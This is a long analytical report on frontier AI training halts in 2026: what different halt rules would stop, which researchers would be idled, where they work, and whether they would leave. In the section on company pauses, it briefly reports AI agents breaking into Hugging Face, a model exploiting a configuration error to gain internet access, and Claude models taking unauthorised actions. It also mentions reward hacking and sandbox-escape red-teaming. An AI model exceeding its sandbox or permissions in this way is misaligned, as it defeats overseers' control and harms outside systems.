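# Where AI researchers would go during a halt in frontier training, and who could keep them

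## What a training halt would stop and who would be idle

A training halt is a stop to the large computing runs that produce the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company can halt on its own, a government can order the companies in its territory to halt, or several governments can agree to halt together. A mutual halt, which would bind both the United States and China, is so far only a proposal. However, in 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each suspended or postponed some of its training, for periods ranging from eleven days to at least six weeks.

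During a halt of months or years, the people who train frontier models could wait, take up other work for the same employer, join another employer or another country's laboratories, or leave AI. Governments have reason to care which they choose, because a country that lost its researchers would restart from a weaker position even if it kept its computers. How many people would face this choice depends on exactly what the halt forbids.

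Frontier training covers every stage of those large runs. A frontier researcher is a scientist or engineer who specializes in designing, running or improving them. An idled researcher is one whose main work the halt forbids, whether or not they are still paid. A frontier engineer who spends the halt fixing security holes on full pay counts as idled, so a halt could idle many people without any layoffs.

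### How companies make a frontier model

A language model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, computers adjust those numbers until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a large body of writing. Pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's largest training run so far, for the GPT-6 Astra model it released in September 2026, used more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

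At this stage, data teams gather and filter the text, and infrastructure engineers keep the chips working together when some fail. Pretraining researchers choose the model's design and decide how to use the available computing power, mostly by trying ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones. Much of the intellectual work therefore happens before the big run starts, on a small fraction of the hardware.

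Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers at this stage build the tasks, the graders and the sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments where the model runs its code. They also look for reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes as a model earning high scores without achieving the intended outcome.

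Evaluation runs alongside training and continues after it. Evaluators and safety researchers measure what the model can do, and red teams (people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses) try to make it misbehave. In deployment, the last stage, inference engineers run the finished model for customers and product engineers build applications around it. "Inference" means running a model, and it also happens throughout research. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of it, because the model has to produce an attempt before it can be scored. So a rule about inference can also stop training work, even if the text of the rule doesn't mention training.

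### What the wording of a halt decides

The narrowest plausible rule would cap the size of training runs. It would not affect products, safety research, or the small experiments that take up much of a pretraining researcher's week. Anthropic's current delay to its next model works roughly like this. UA.News reports that small-scale research continues at the company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, expects that research to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Under such a rule, the people who run large training jobs would have the least to do, but they could move to working on the clusters that serve customers.

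A rule that stopped pretraining but allowed reinforcement learning would idle even fewer people. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) objected that a company that had just finished pretraining could spend the "pause" on reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic had also moved researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is a sacrifice. The transfers are some evidence of a real slowdown, but a company might also lend out staff during a natural lull between runs.

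Some proposals limit what a model can do and leave the size of the run alone. Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, and he gives no concrete values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI has suggested basing thresholds largely on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th fragment that actually came next, then over $N$ fragments

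$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always split its probability evenly between eight text fragments, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Pretraining is the work of lowering this number, so a perplexity limit would affect pretraining researchers most. It would also cover a small, clever run that a cap on computing power would miss. But researchers would find it harder to know in advance whether an experiment was lawful, since nobody can be sure how good a model will be before training it.

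Restrictions on tool use affect people whom a size cap would not. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared workloads one by one. Safety research also had to wait, although OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment workloads to the new, secure environments first.

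The widest rule would forbid algorithm research, the search for methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. Because this work can run on a few chips, the ban would idle people in universities and small companies as well as in the large laboratories. A regulator would also have to decide which experiments count as algorithm research, and the line is unclear. OpenAI's August post describes better graders and more honest models as alignment work, but a better grader can also help train a more capable model. Safety researchers might spend much of the halt disputing which of their experiments are allowed.

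The table gives a rough estimate of who would be idle under each rule. It is inferred from the division of labour above, since nobody has tried what the last column describes.

| Staff | Cap on large runs | Ban on tool use by the strongest models | Ban on algorithm research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researchers | Lose the final run, keep small experiments | Lose AI help with code and experiments | Idle |
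| Reinforcement learning researchers | Keep small runs | Mostly idle | Idle |
| Infrastructure engineers | Move to serving existing models | Busy with security | Move to serving existing models |
| Evaluators and safety researchers | Busy | Partly idle until secure systems are ready | Busy, with disputes over the boundary |
| Inference and product engineers | Busy | Busy, unless the ban covers customers' agents | Busy |

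Another kind of limit, a delay before new models can be used in AI research, may leave no researchers idle. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Its CEO, Amodei, wants a law with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would restrict AI assistants but not human researchers, so if anything it should raise the demand for people.

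### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, whereas a cap on large runs would have stopped the large run and let the smaller ones continue. OpenAI was sorting work more by how secure its environment was than by size.

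The pause created a good deal of work for staff as well as stopping some. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI's August post mentions "substantial engineering work" on isolating workloads and extending monitoring, but gives no count of the people involved. Monitoring used about 20% of the computing power of the inference it covered.

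The second pause was broader. After a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Russian outlet The Insider dates the start to 28 September, which would make the pause three days long, but OpenAI's own count of 11 days is more reliable.

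OpenAI staff worked on security during the halt. They had teams of AI agents try to break out of the company's research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. OpenAI then repaired the flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company kept internet access blocked when training resumed. Researchers therefore returned to somewhat different working conditions.

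Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. The company paused some training environments after Claude models took unauthorised actions, and used the time to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). According to Anthropic's post of 31 August, these were higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and the pause lasted several weeks. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features.

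The most concrete number from that summer, 150, is a count of product engineers, whose work would stay legal during a halt on frontier training. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the transfers started in April, so the company can't have made all of them in response to the pause. The pretraining researchers are more like the researchers a halt would idle, but Axios gives no number for them.

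Anthropic's second slowdown is still under way. In the autumn the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and he would extend it if he were not satisfied with progress on security by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company also held back full internal use of one frontier model.

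Here the staff who moved much more closely resemble the people a halt would idle. Dozens of technical staff have gone to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Diario TI reports that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of capabilities work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that those 100 have already moved. UA.News, like Diario TI, describes the transfers as still under way, which seems the safer reading.

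This is the only direct evidence about idled frontier researchers, and it is thin. The pauses were short and the staff expected training to restart, so few had cause to look for another job or worry about losing their skills. The published accounts describe transfers but no layoffs. (OpenAI did dismiss three safety researchers, citing its rules on confidential information, a reason the three dispute.) There was also an urgent backlog. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but such a backlog seems very unlikely to keep pretraining specialists busy for three years.

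The larger difference is that rivals kept training. A researcher at OpenAI in September could have gone to a competitor and continued the same work. Under a mutual halt, no company in either country could lawfully offer that work.

A laboratory that pauses alone also has a reason to keep the pause short. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to this problem, in which each laboratory may prefer that all slow down but loses by slowing alone. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a proposed collective pause as a synchronised suspension by frontier laboratories in several countries, subject to effective verification. Verification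 would remove much of the pressure to resume quickly, so a mutual halt could last far longer than any pause in the 2026 record.

### Three illustrative halts

No US–China commitment to pause training is publicly known as of early December 2026. In August, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that no formal agreement to pause or slow down existed at all. The two governments have since moved towards an incident-reporting hotline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) applauds the White House for the hotline and for encouraging further cooperation. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reads this as an objection to pausing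 without China, and complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

Any mutual halt is therefore hypothetical, and its effect on researchers would depend heavily on its length and scope. Three cases cover most of the possibilities. In all three, companies may keep selling and running their existing models, and evaluation and safety research stay legal.

The first is a three-month halt on large training runs in one or both countries. It is about twice as long as the minimum delay Anthropic has announced, and small experiments would continue, so the 2026 pauses are a reasonable but imperfect guide to it. Most frontier researchers would probably stay where they are.

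The second case is a one-year mutual halt on large training runs that also covers later reinforcement learning but still allows small experiments. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the halt would last as long as that whole lead. Pretraining researchers could keep testing ideas but could not find out whether they hold at full scale, which is a large part of what these researchers know how to do.

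The third is a three-year mutual halt that also restricts algorithm research at any scale. It lasts about a hundred times as long as OpenAI's September pause and rules out the small experiments that would keep researchers in practice during the other two. Pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers in both countries would lose all of their main work, but a laboratory in a country that had not joined the halt could still offer it to them.

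## Where AI researchers work today and how often they change country

Neither the United States nor China appears to publish a count of its frontier researchers, so analysts usually study people who publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. This group is much broader than the people a halt would idle, since many study or teach at universities and have never worked on a large training run. But analysts have tracked NeurIPS authors since 2019 with roughly the same method, so the results are the best available evidence on where researchers work and how often they move.

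### How the balance has shifted since 2019

MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, began a series of studies by sampling 675 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2019. About 59% of them worked at US institutions and 11% at Chinese ones, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). MacroPolo repeated the study for 2022 and closed in 2025. Damien Ma, its former managing director, then revived the series with Binyi Yang at Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The new edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, appeared in September 2026.

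NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of those authors from first degree to current employer. They found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in their 2022 figures.

The Economist also found China ahead, by 37% to 32%, in its own count from a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA* presents the count in Spanish.

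| Conference year and source | Authors in sample | Working in US | Working in China | First degree from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 675 | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | Smaller random sample | 42% | 28% | Nearly half |
| 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 3,153 | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 34% | 41% | 57% |
| 2025, The Economist | Nearly 4,000 | 32% | 37% | 51% |

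The two rows for 2022 differ by four points for the United States, probably because Ma and Yang recalculated that year from a larger sample. The American decline since 2022 is therefore 12 points from their figure or 8 from MacroPolo's. China's gain is 13 or 14 points with either starting figure.

A country's share can also fall while its number of researchers grows. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. If the traced authors resemble the rest, the number working in the United States roughly doubled over the three years, from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. The United States lost its lead while its pool was growing quickly, so the change in shares is not evidence of an exodus.

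### What conference authorship misses

The largest gap in the data is in industry. Ma and Yang acknowledge that their sample has too many academics and too few company researchers. According to Hindustan Times, they say this affects the direction of the result for Europe but not for the United States or China. Even if the direction is right, the size of China's lead could easily be wrong, because the leading American laboratories publish little of their frontier work. A pretraining researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic may go years without a conference paper and so never enter the data.

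Applied to all 25,677 authors, China's lead of 6.4 points comes to about 1,600 people. The two countries would be level if the United States had 1,600 more unpublished researchers of the same standard than China has, and a handful of large companies could plausibly employ that many. Google ranked first among workplaces in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua University now lead, as Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. Some of that change may also reflect company researchers publishing less.

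Students make up 47% of AI researchers in China and 30% in the West, according to Digital Science, a data company cited by La Nación. Digital Science also counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, as reported in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Removing students at those rates still leaves China well ahead, with about 27,000 researchers to about 10,000 in the United States. But neither number is a good measure of the frontier training workforce, since most active AI researchers work on something else. A doctoral student who has trained only small models would lose little in a halt on large runs.

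The tracing method adds some error. Authors report their own careers on OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, and Ma and Yang could follow only those who kept a structured profile. They processed the profiles with AI coding tools and had people check the results. If Chinese authors fill in their profiles more often than others, the method would exaggerate China's share. The Economist's sample started from papers rather than profiles, and 51% of its authors have Chinese first degrees, against 57% in Ma and Yang's, so there may be a modest bias of this kind.

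"Origin" in all these studies means the country of a person's first degree. Someone born in Shanghai who went to college in California counts as American. The studies therefore probably undercount China-born researchers in the United States.

The data lag behind policy. Ma and Yang recorded where people worked in 2026, the year after the conference, but many of them had chosen the United States years earlier. Experts warn in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* that the effects of recent US visa restrictions and research cuts may not show yet.

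### Graduates who stay and researchers who return

China's rising share could come from Chinese graduates who never leave, researchers who come back, or foreigners who move there. Predicting what a halt would do to the American pool requires knowing how much each group contributes, because recruiting returnees takes people away from American laboratories and hiring graduates who never left China does not.

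Foreigners contribute almost nothing. About 97% of the traced authors working in China took their first degree there, according to Hindustan Times.

The rest of the increase has two causes of roughly equal size. First, China produces far more of these researchers. The number of traced authors with Chinese first degrees rose from 1,460 to 5,903, and their share of the sample rose from 46% to 57%. *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, WRAL TechWire's article on MacroPolo's 2022 results, reports that China had added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018. Second, 69% of authors with Chinese first degrees now work in China, up from 57% in 2022.

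The Carnegie Endowment calls that 69% a retention rate, but it includes researchers who left and came back. Someone who left Tsinghua for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then joined a company in Beijing counts as retained, as does someone who never left Beijing.

The Economist's analysis, as reported by La Nación, found that 12% of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China in 2019, and 28% had in 2025. Returnees' share of all Chinese authors rose less than these figures suggest, because the foreign-trained group has shrunk as a share of the total as many more people do their graduate study in China.

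A little algebra shows how much. Let $s$ be the share of authors with Chinese first degrees who work in China, and $r$ the share of foreign-trained authors who came back. Suppose that everyone who did graduate study in China stayed there. Then the share who trained abroad, $a$, satisfies

$$s = (1-a) + ar, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{1-s}{1-r},$$

and returnees make up a share $ar$ of all authors with Chinese first degrees.

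In 2019, 37% of authors with Chinese first degrees were working in China, according to MacroPolo. If 12% of those who left had returned, then out of every hundred such authors about 28 had never left and about 9 had left and returned. In 2025, 69% were working in China. With a return rate of 28%, about 57 in every hundred had never left and about 12 had left and returned. Returnees therefore account for roughly a tenth of the rise in the share working in China between 2019 and 2025.

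This calculation combines three different samples, so its exact numbers are unreliable. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* independently reports that about three-fifths of these researchers continued their studies in China, close to the 57% the formula gives. The calculation also assumes that all home-trained researchers stay, which is too strong. In Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage project that follows doctoral graduates, 79% of those with Chinese doctorates now work in China. Relaxing the assumption would leave even fewer returnees, so 12 in a hundred is probably too high.

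Even so, returnees are a substantial group. Twelve percent would be about 700 people in the Carnegie Endowment sample, or a sixth of its authors who have Chinese first degrees and work in China. Another 1,800 or so people in the sample have Chinese first degrees but work elsewhere, mostly in the United States. During a halt, any further returnees would come from that group.

The *China AI Atlas* reports that researchers who return home tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorates. If that holds, many people who finished doctorates in the United States between about 2017 and 2020 would probably go home around 2027 with or without a halt. Observers could easily blame a halt for all the departures that happened during it.

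### How often researchers leave the United States

The most direct evidence on departures comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who also work at the Carnegie Endowment. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included exactly 100 researchers at US institutions who had earned their first degrees in China. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of them worked.

Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or were postdocs. More than half of the company employees worked for one of seven technology giants, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Many of the 87 had moved from universities into industry over the six years, so the group changed sector far more readily than country.

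Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates stayed long term. This group stayed at nearly the same rate despite years of visa delays, criminal cases against Chinese scientists that often collapsed, and pandemic travel bans. Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising", according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

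With a sample of only 100, the true share who moved to China could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. The method also compares only two dates, so it misses anyone who left and came back in between. It excludes people who arrived after 2019, who have had less time to buy homes or get permanent residence and may leave more readily.

The ten who left also mattered more than their number suggests. Two founded companies (one of them Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models), two took leadership roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. If the people who leave are the ones able to build a laboratory, a headcount would miss most of the effect of their leaving.

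Frontier training was expanding in both countries throughout this period. The 87 who stayed could do the work they had trained for without moving, and the world's best-equipped laboratories were nearby. A halt in the United States alone would remove that reason to stay for the frontier researchers among them. Under a mutual halt, they would find no frontier training in China either. So 87% is a reasonable starting point for a mutual halt, but it could badly overstate how many would stay if only the United States stopped.

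Two widely repeated numbers describe where researchers have ended up, though they seem to describe movement between the countries. The first is a ratio of 30 to 1. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times, reports 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States for each one who made "the opposite journey". This could be misread as 30 people moving to the United States for each one who goes back to China.

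The Carnegie Endowment divides the number of people with Chinese first degrees working in the United States by the number with American first degrees working in China. An engineer with a Chinese first degree who leaves Google for Tencent doesn't appear in the second number. The ratio therefore measures how rarely people with American first degrees go to work in China, and is almost no use for measuring how many Chinese researchers return.

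The second number in the ratio also represents very few people. About 1,800 traced authors with Chinese first degrees work outside China, so at most about 60 Americans, by this definition, can be working in China. The same reasoning gives at most about 14 for 2022, when the ratio was 46 to 1. A few dozen people could account for the whole change from 46 to 30, and some of them may be Chinese-born people who went to college in the United States and then went home.

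The reported 2025 "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and net loss of 1,729 for China compare where researchers work with where they took their first degree, so they include moves made in any year. About 4,174 traced authors work in China and 5,903 took their first degree there, a difference of 1,729. Someone who took a first degree abroad and moved to California in 2005 counts towards the American gain just as much as someone who arrived in 2025.

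Measures of recent movement are less favourable to the United States. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes a report that tracked twelve-month averages of people entering and leaving. The report found that net arrivals of top AI talent had been falling since late 2022, until as many people were leaving as arriving. This is consistent with the Carnegie Endowment figures, because a country can have a large surplus of foreign researchers without gaining more.

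The University of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* finds that US retention of top AI researchers has declined steadily since 2009. The Carnegie Endowment puts retention at 89%, about the same as in 2022, but only for people with American first degrees. They are the researchers least likely to leave, and they make up about a third of the traced authors working in the country, so the steady rate is weak evidence that the US is keeping the other two-thirds.

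Recruiters count more than 30 senior researchers who moved from the United States to China in the twelve months before April 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). That is up from single digits the year before, but small compared with the thousands of China-educated researchers in the United States.

### How many people work at the leading laboratories

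Few headcounts of frontier training teams are published, and the nearest substitutes are lists of people credited on particular models. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, identified 356 authors across the seven foundational papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, up to its V4 model of April 2026. Some of them may have left, so this isn't a count of current staff.

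La Nación reports that The Economist examined 483 people whom the American company OpenAI credited on GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025. The list includes marketing, design and leadership staff as well as AI researchers, so the number who trained the model must be smaller.

These lists suggest that a frontier model takes a few hundred people. If ten to fifteen laboratories in the two countries have teams of that size, a halt would idle roughly 3,000 to 7,000 people. This is a guess, since the number of laboratories and the size of their teams are both uncertain. But it is far smaller than the 65,000 active researchers Digital Science counts in the two countries, and in a group that small, the departure of a few dozen experienced people could matter.

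The share of foreign researchers is clearer for conference authors than for laboratory staff. In 2019, 27% of sampled conference authors at US institutions had first degrees from Chinese universities. MacroPolo put the share at 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA. The Economist found about 35% for 2025, equal to the share with American first degrees, whereas Ma and Yang found a four-point increase since 2022. The two disagree about the recent trend, but by either estimate at least a third of the authors working in the United States probably went to college in China.

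Figures from individual companies vary widely. Half of the researchers on a leaked list for Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to La Nación. At OpenAI, 15% of the GPT-5 contributors, or about 70 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. This probably understates the share among OpenAI's researchers, because the contributors include marketing and design staff. It also omits people born in China who took all their degrees abroad. The Meta list covers a small team hired at great expense and may not resemble the rest of the company.

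DeepSeek depends much less on foreign experience. Over half of its authors have never held an affiliation outside China, according to the Hoover Institution. Most of those who trained in the United States went home, and how long they had stayed there did not meaningfully predict whether they returned. These findings can't be used to estimate how many Chinese researchers in America will go back, because most DeepSeek authors chose to work for a Chinese company. They do suggest that researchers may leave the United States even after living there for a long time.

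The two countries would therefore face different risks in a halt. Only about 34% of the traced authors working in the United States took their first degree there. The other 2,300 or so came from elsewhere, and many of them could go back to a country where they already know the language and have family. In China, only about 125 traced authors came from elsewhere, so Chinese laboratories would lose very few people that way. A researcher who left China would usually have to emigrate. These data don't show how many of the 2,300 in the United States hold citizenship or permanent residence, which would largely determine how many a layoff could force to leave the country.

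## Changing employer, changing sector or leaving AI

AI researchers change employer far more often than they change country, so most people who left a halted laboratory would probably look for work in the same country. A researcher still on the payroll would weigh waiting for training to resume against the best job on offer elsewhere.

### What an idled researcher would weigh

Frontier laboratories pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments. Someone who leaves keeps the vested shares and loses the rest, so only the unvested shares reward staying.

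Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in shares, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, or about $44 million each on average. More than half hold over $10 million and nearly 600 over $100 million, according to estimates in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The estimates don't separate vested from unvested shares, so employees who leave might lose only a small part of these amounts.

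Unlike vesting, the limits on selling Anthropic shares don't seem to depend on staying at the company, since the timetable in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* covers current and former employees together. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must schedule their sales in advance. Most of an employee's wealth will therefore depend on the share price for months, whether they stay or leave.

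A halt could raise or lower that price. A company that stopped alone could lose customers to rivals with newer models. If every company stopped, each would save the cost of training new models, which might support profits for a while. But investors also pay for expected growth, which a long halt would put in doubt. Prices can also fall for unrelated reasons. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi describes a sharp market drop in late November, soon after Anthropic listed.

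The other considerations are harder to value in money. Top researchers say they care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. A halt would remove much of this at the idled laboratory, and most of it at rivals if they had also stopped. Frontier research also depends on teams that have worked together for a long time, so the departure of one respected researcher can make several others more likely to go. Moving can also mean uprooting a family or facing a legal claim from the old employer.

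Some researchers also believe that they will be highly paid for only a few more years, because AI systems will take over more of the work of improving AI. They seem to have the most to lose from waiting out a halt, although the halt would probably delay that automation too, so part of their high-pay period might move to after it.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher at a US laboratory compares two plans for the next three years, staying throughout or leaving on the day the halt begins. All the numbers below are invented and are modest by the standards of the best-paid staff. The value placed on the work is the pay the researcher would give up to do it, so it covers computing power, colleagues and purpose.

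| Item, in millions of dollars | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 a year in salary | 1.5 a year in salary and new shares |
| Unvested shares at today's price | 3.0, vesting evenly over three years | Lost |
| Value placed on the work | 0.8 a year once training resumes, nothing before | 0.5 a year |
| One-off cost of moving | None | 0.5 |

Let $T$ be the length of the halt in years, and $m$ the share price as a fraction of today's price. The advantage of staying, in millions of dollars, is

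$$A = \big[1.5 + 3m + 0.8(3-T)\big] - \big[4.5 + 1.5 - 0.5\big] = 3m - 1.6 - 0.8T.$$

| Length of halt | Share price unchanged | Share price 30% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | Stay, better by 1.2 | Stay, better by 0.3 |
| One year | Stay, better by 0.6 | Leave, better by 0.3 |
| Three years | Leave, better by 1.0 | Leave, better by 1.9 |

At today's share price, the researcher would wait out a halt of up to 21 months. If the price fell 30%, they would stay through a halt of only about seven and a half months. Such a fall alone could therefore cause a laboratory to lose people during a one-year halt who would otherwise have stayed.

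The table assumes that the researcher knows when the halt will end, but a one-year halt might be extended, and the researcher could wait to see whether it is. If the share price doesn't change, leaving at once is worth 5.5 million dollars over the three years. Waiting is worth 6.1 million if training resumes after a year, and 5.0 million if the halt is extended to three years and the researcher leaves at that point. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of an extension is below about 55%. This suggests that few people would leave on the first day, and that departures would cluster when governments announced an extension.

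The result also depends on the outside offer. Based on the earlier figures, a mutual halt might idle 3,000 to 7,000 people, and if many of them looked for work at once, employers could pay less. If outside pay dropped by a fifth, to 1.2 million a year, leaving during a three-year halt would be worth 0.9 million less, and its advantage over staying would almost vanish. A retention payment would also reduce that advantage.

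### Moving to a rival laboratory

In recent years, researchers who left one frontier laboratory have often joined another. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracks 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the twelve months to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors, with 25% joining Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

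The best-known recruiting push came in summer 2025, when Meta was staffing its new Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers himself, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition that year drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

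Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between leading laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, including 13 in June 2025. Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Because the list relies on public reports, it mostly captures people famous enough to make the news.

Chinese companies have also had trouble keeping researchers. Tencent hired a senior researcher from a Singapore laboratory in February 2026 and lost him within nine months, according to Chinese media reports cited in VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì*.

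Broader data cover retention and turnover. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. Zeki counts how many researchers and engineers a company hires for each one who leaves.

| Company | Still there after two years | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
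| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64%, whole company | 3 (2025) |

According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire's figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so they describe the market before Meta's recruiting drive. They also include sales and office staff. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of these employees a year and OpenAI about 18%. At those rates, 28% of Anthropic's new hires and 45% of OpenAI's would leave within three years even without a halt. Anyone measuring the effect of a three-year halt would have to subtract this ordinary turnover.

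Established staff seem to leave less often. SignalFire (2026) puts yearly attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%.

Zeki's ratios look more dramatic, but they depend heavily on hiring. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and OpenAI's by about 97%. If growth in 2025 matched those averages, the ratios imply that departures that year equalled about 7% of Anthropic's staff at the start of the year and 21% of OpenAI's. Some of those who left would have joined during the year, so the true rates are probably lower. The laboratories would hire far fewer people during a halt, so Anthropic's ratio would fall sharply even if its researchers were no more inclined to leave than before.

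Under a mutual halt, a researcher would gain little by moving between laboratories. In the worked example, moving to a halted rival for the same pay and shares would be worth 0.5 million less than staying, because of the cost of moving. Some researchers would still move for reasons such as a better manager or a larger share grant. But most of the moves of 2025 and 2026 were between companies racing to train better models, and a halt would remove much of the motive for such moves.

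An exempt laboratory would be much more attractive. If it matched the outside pay in the example and offered frontier work throughout, joining would be worth 6.4 million over three years. Staying is worth 6.1 million in a one-year halt and 4.5 million in a three-year halt, so the researcher would leave in both cases. However, the laboratory might well be abroad. If moving there cost 1.5 million instead of 0.5 million, joining would be worth 5.4 million, slightly less than an ordinary job at home.

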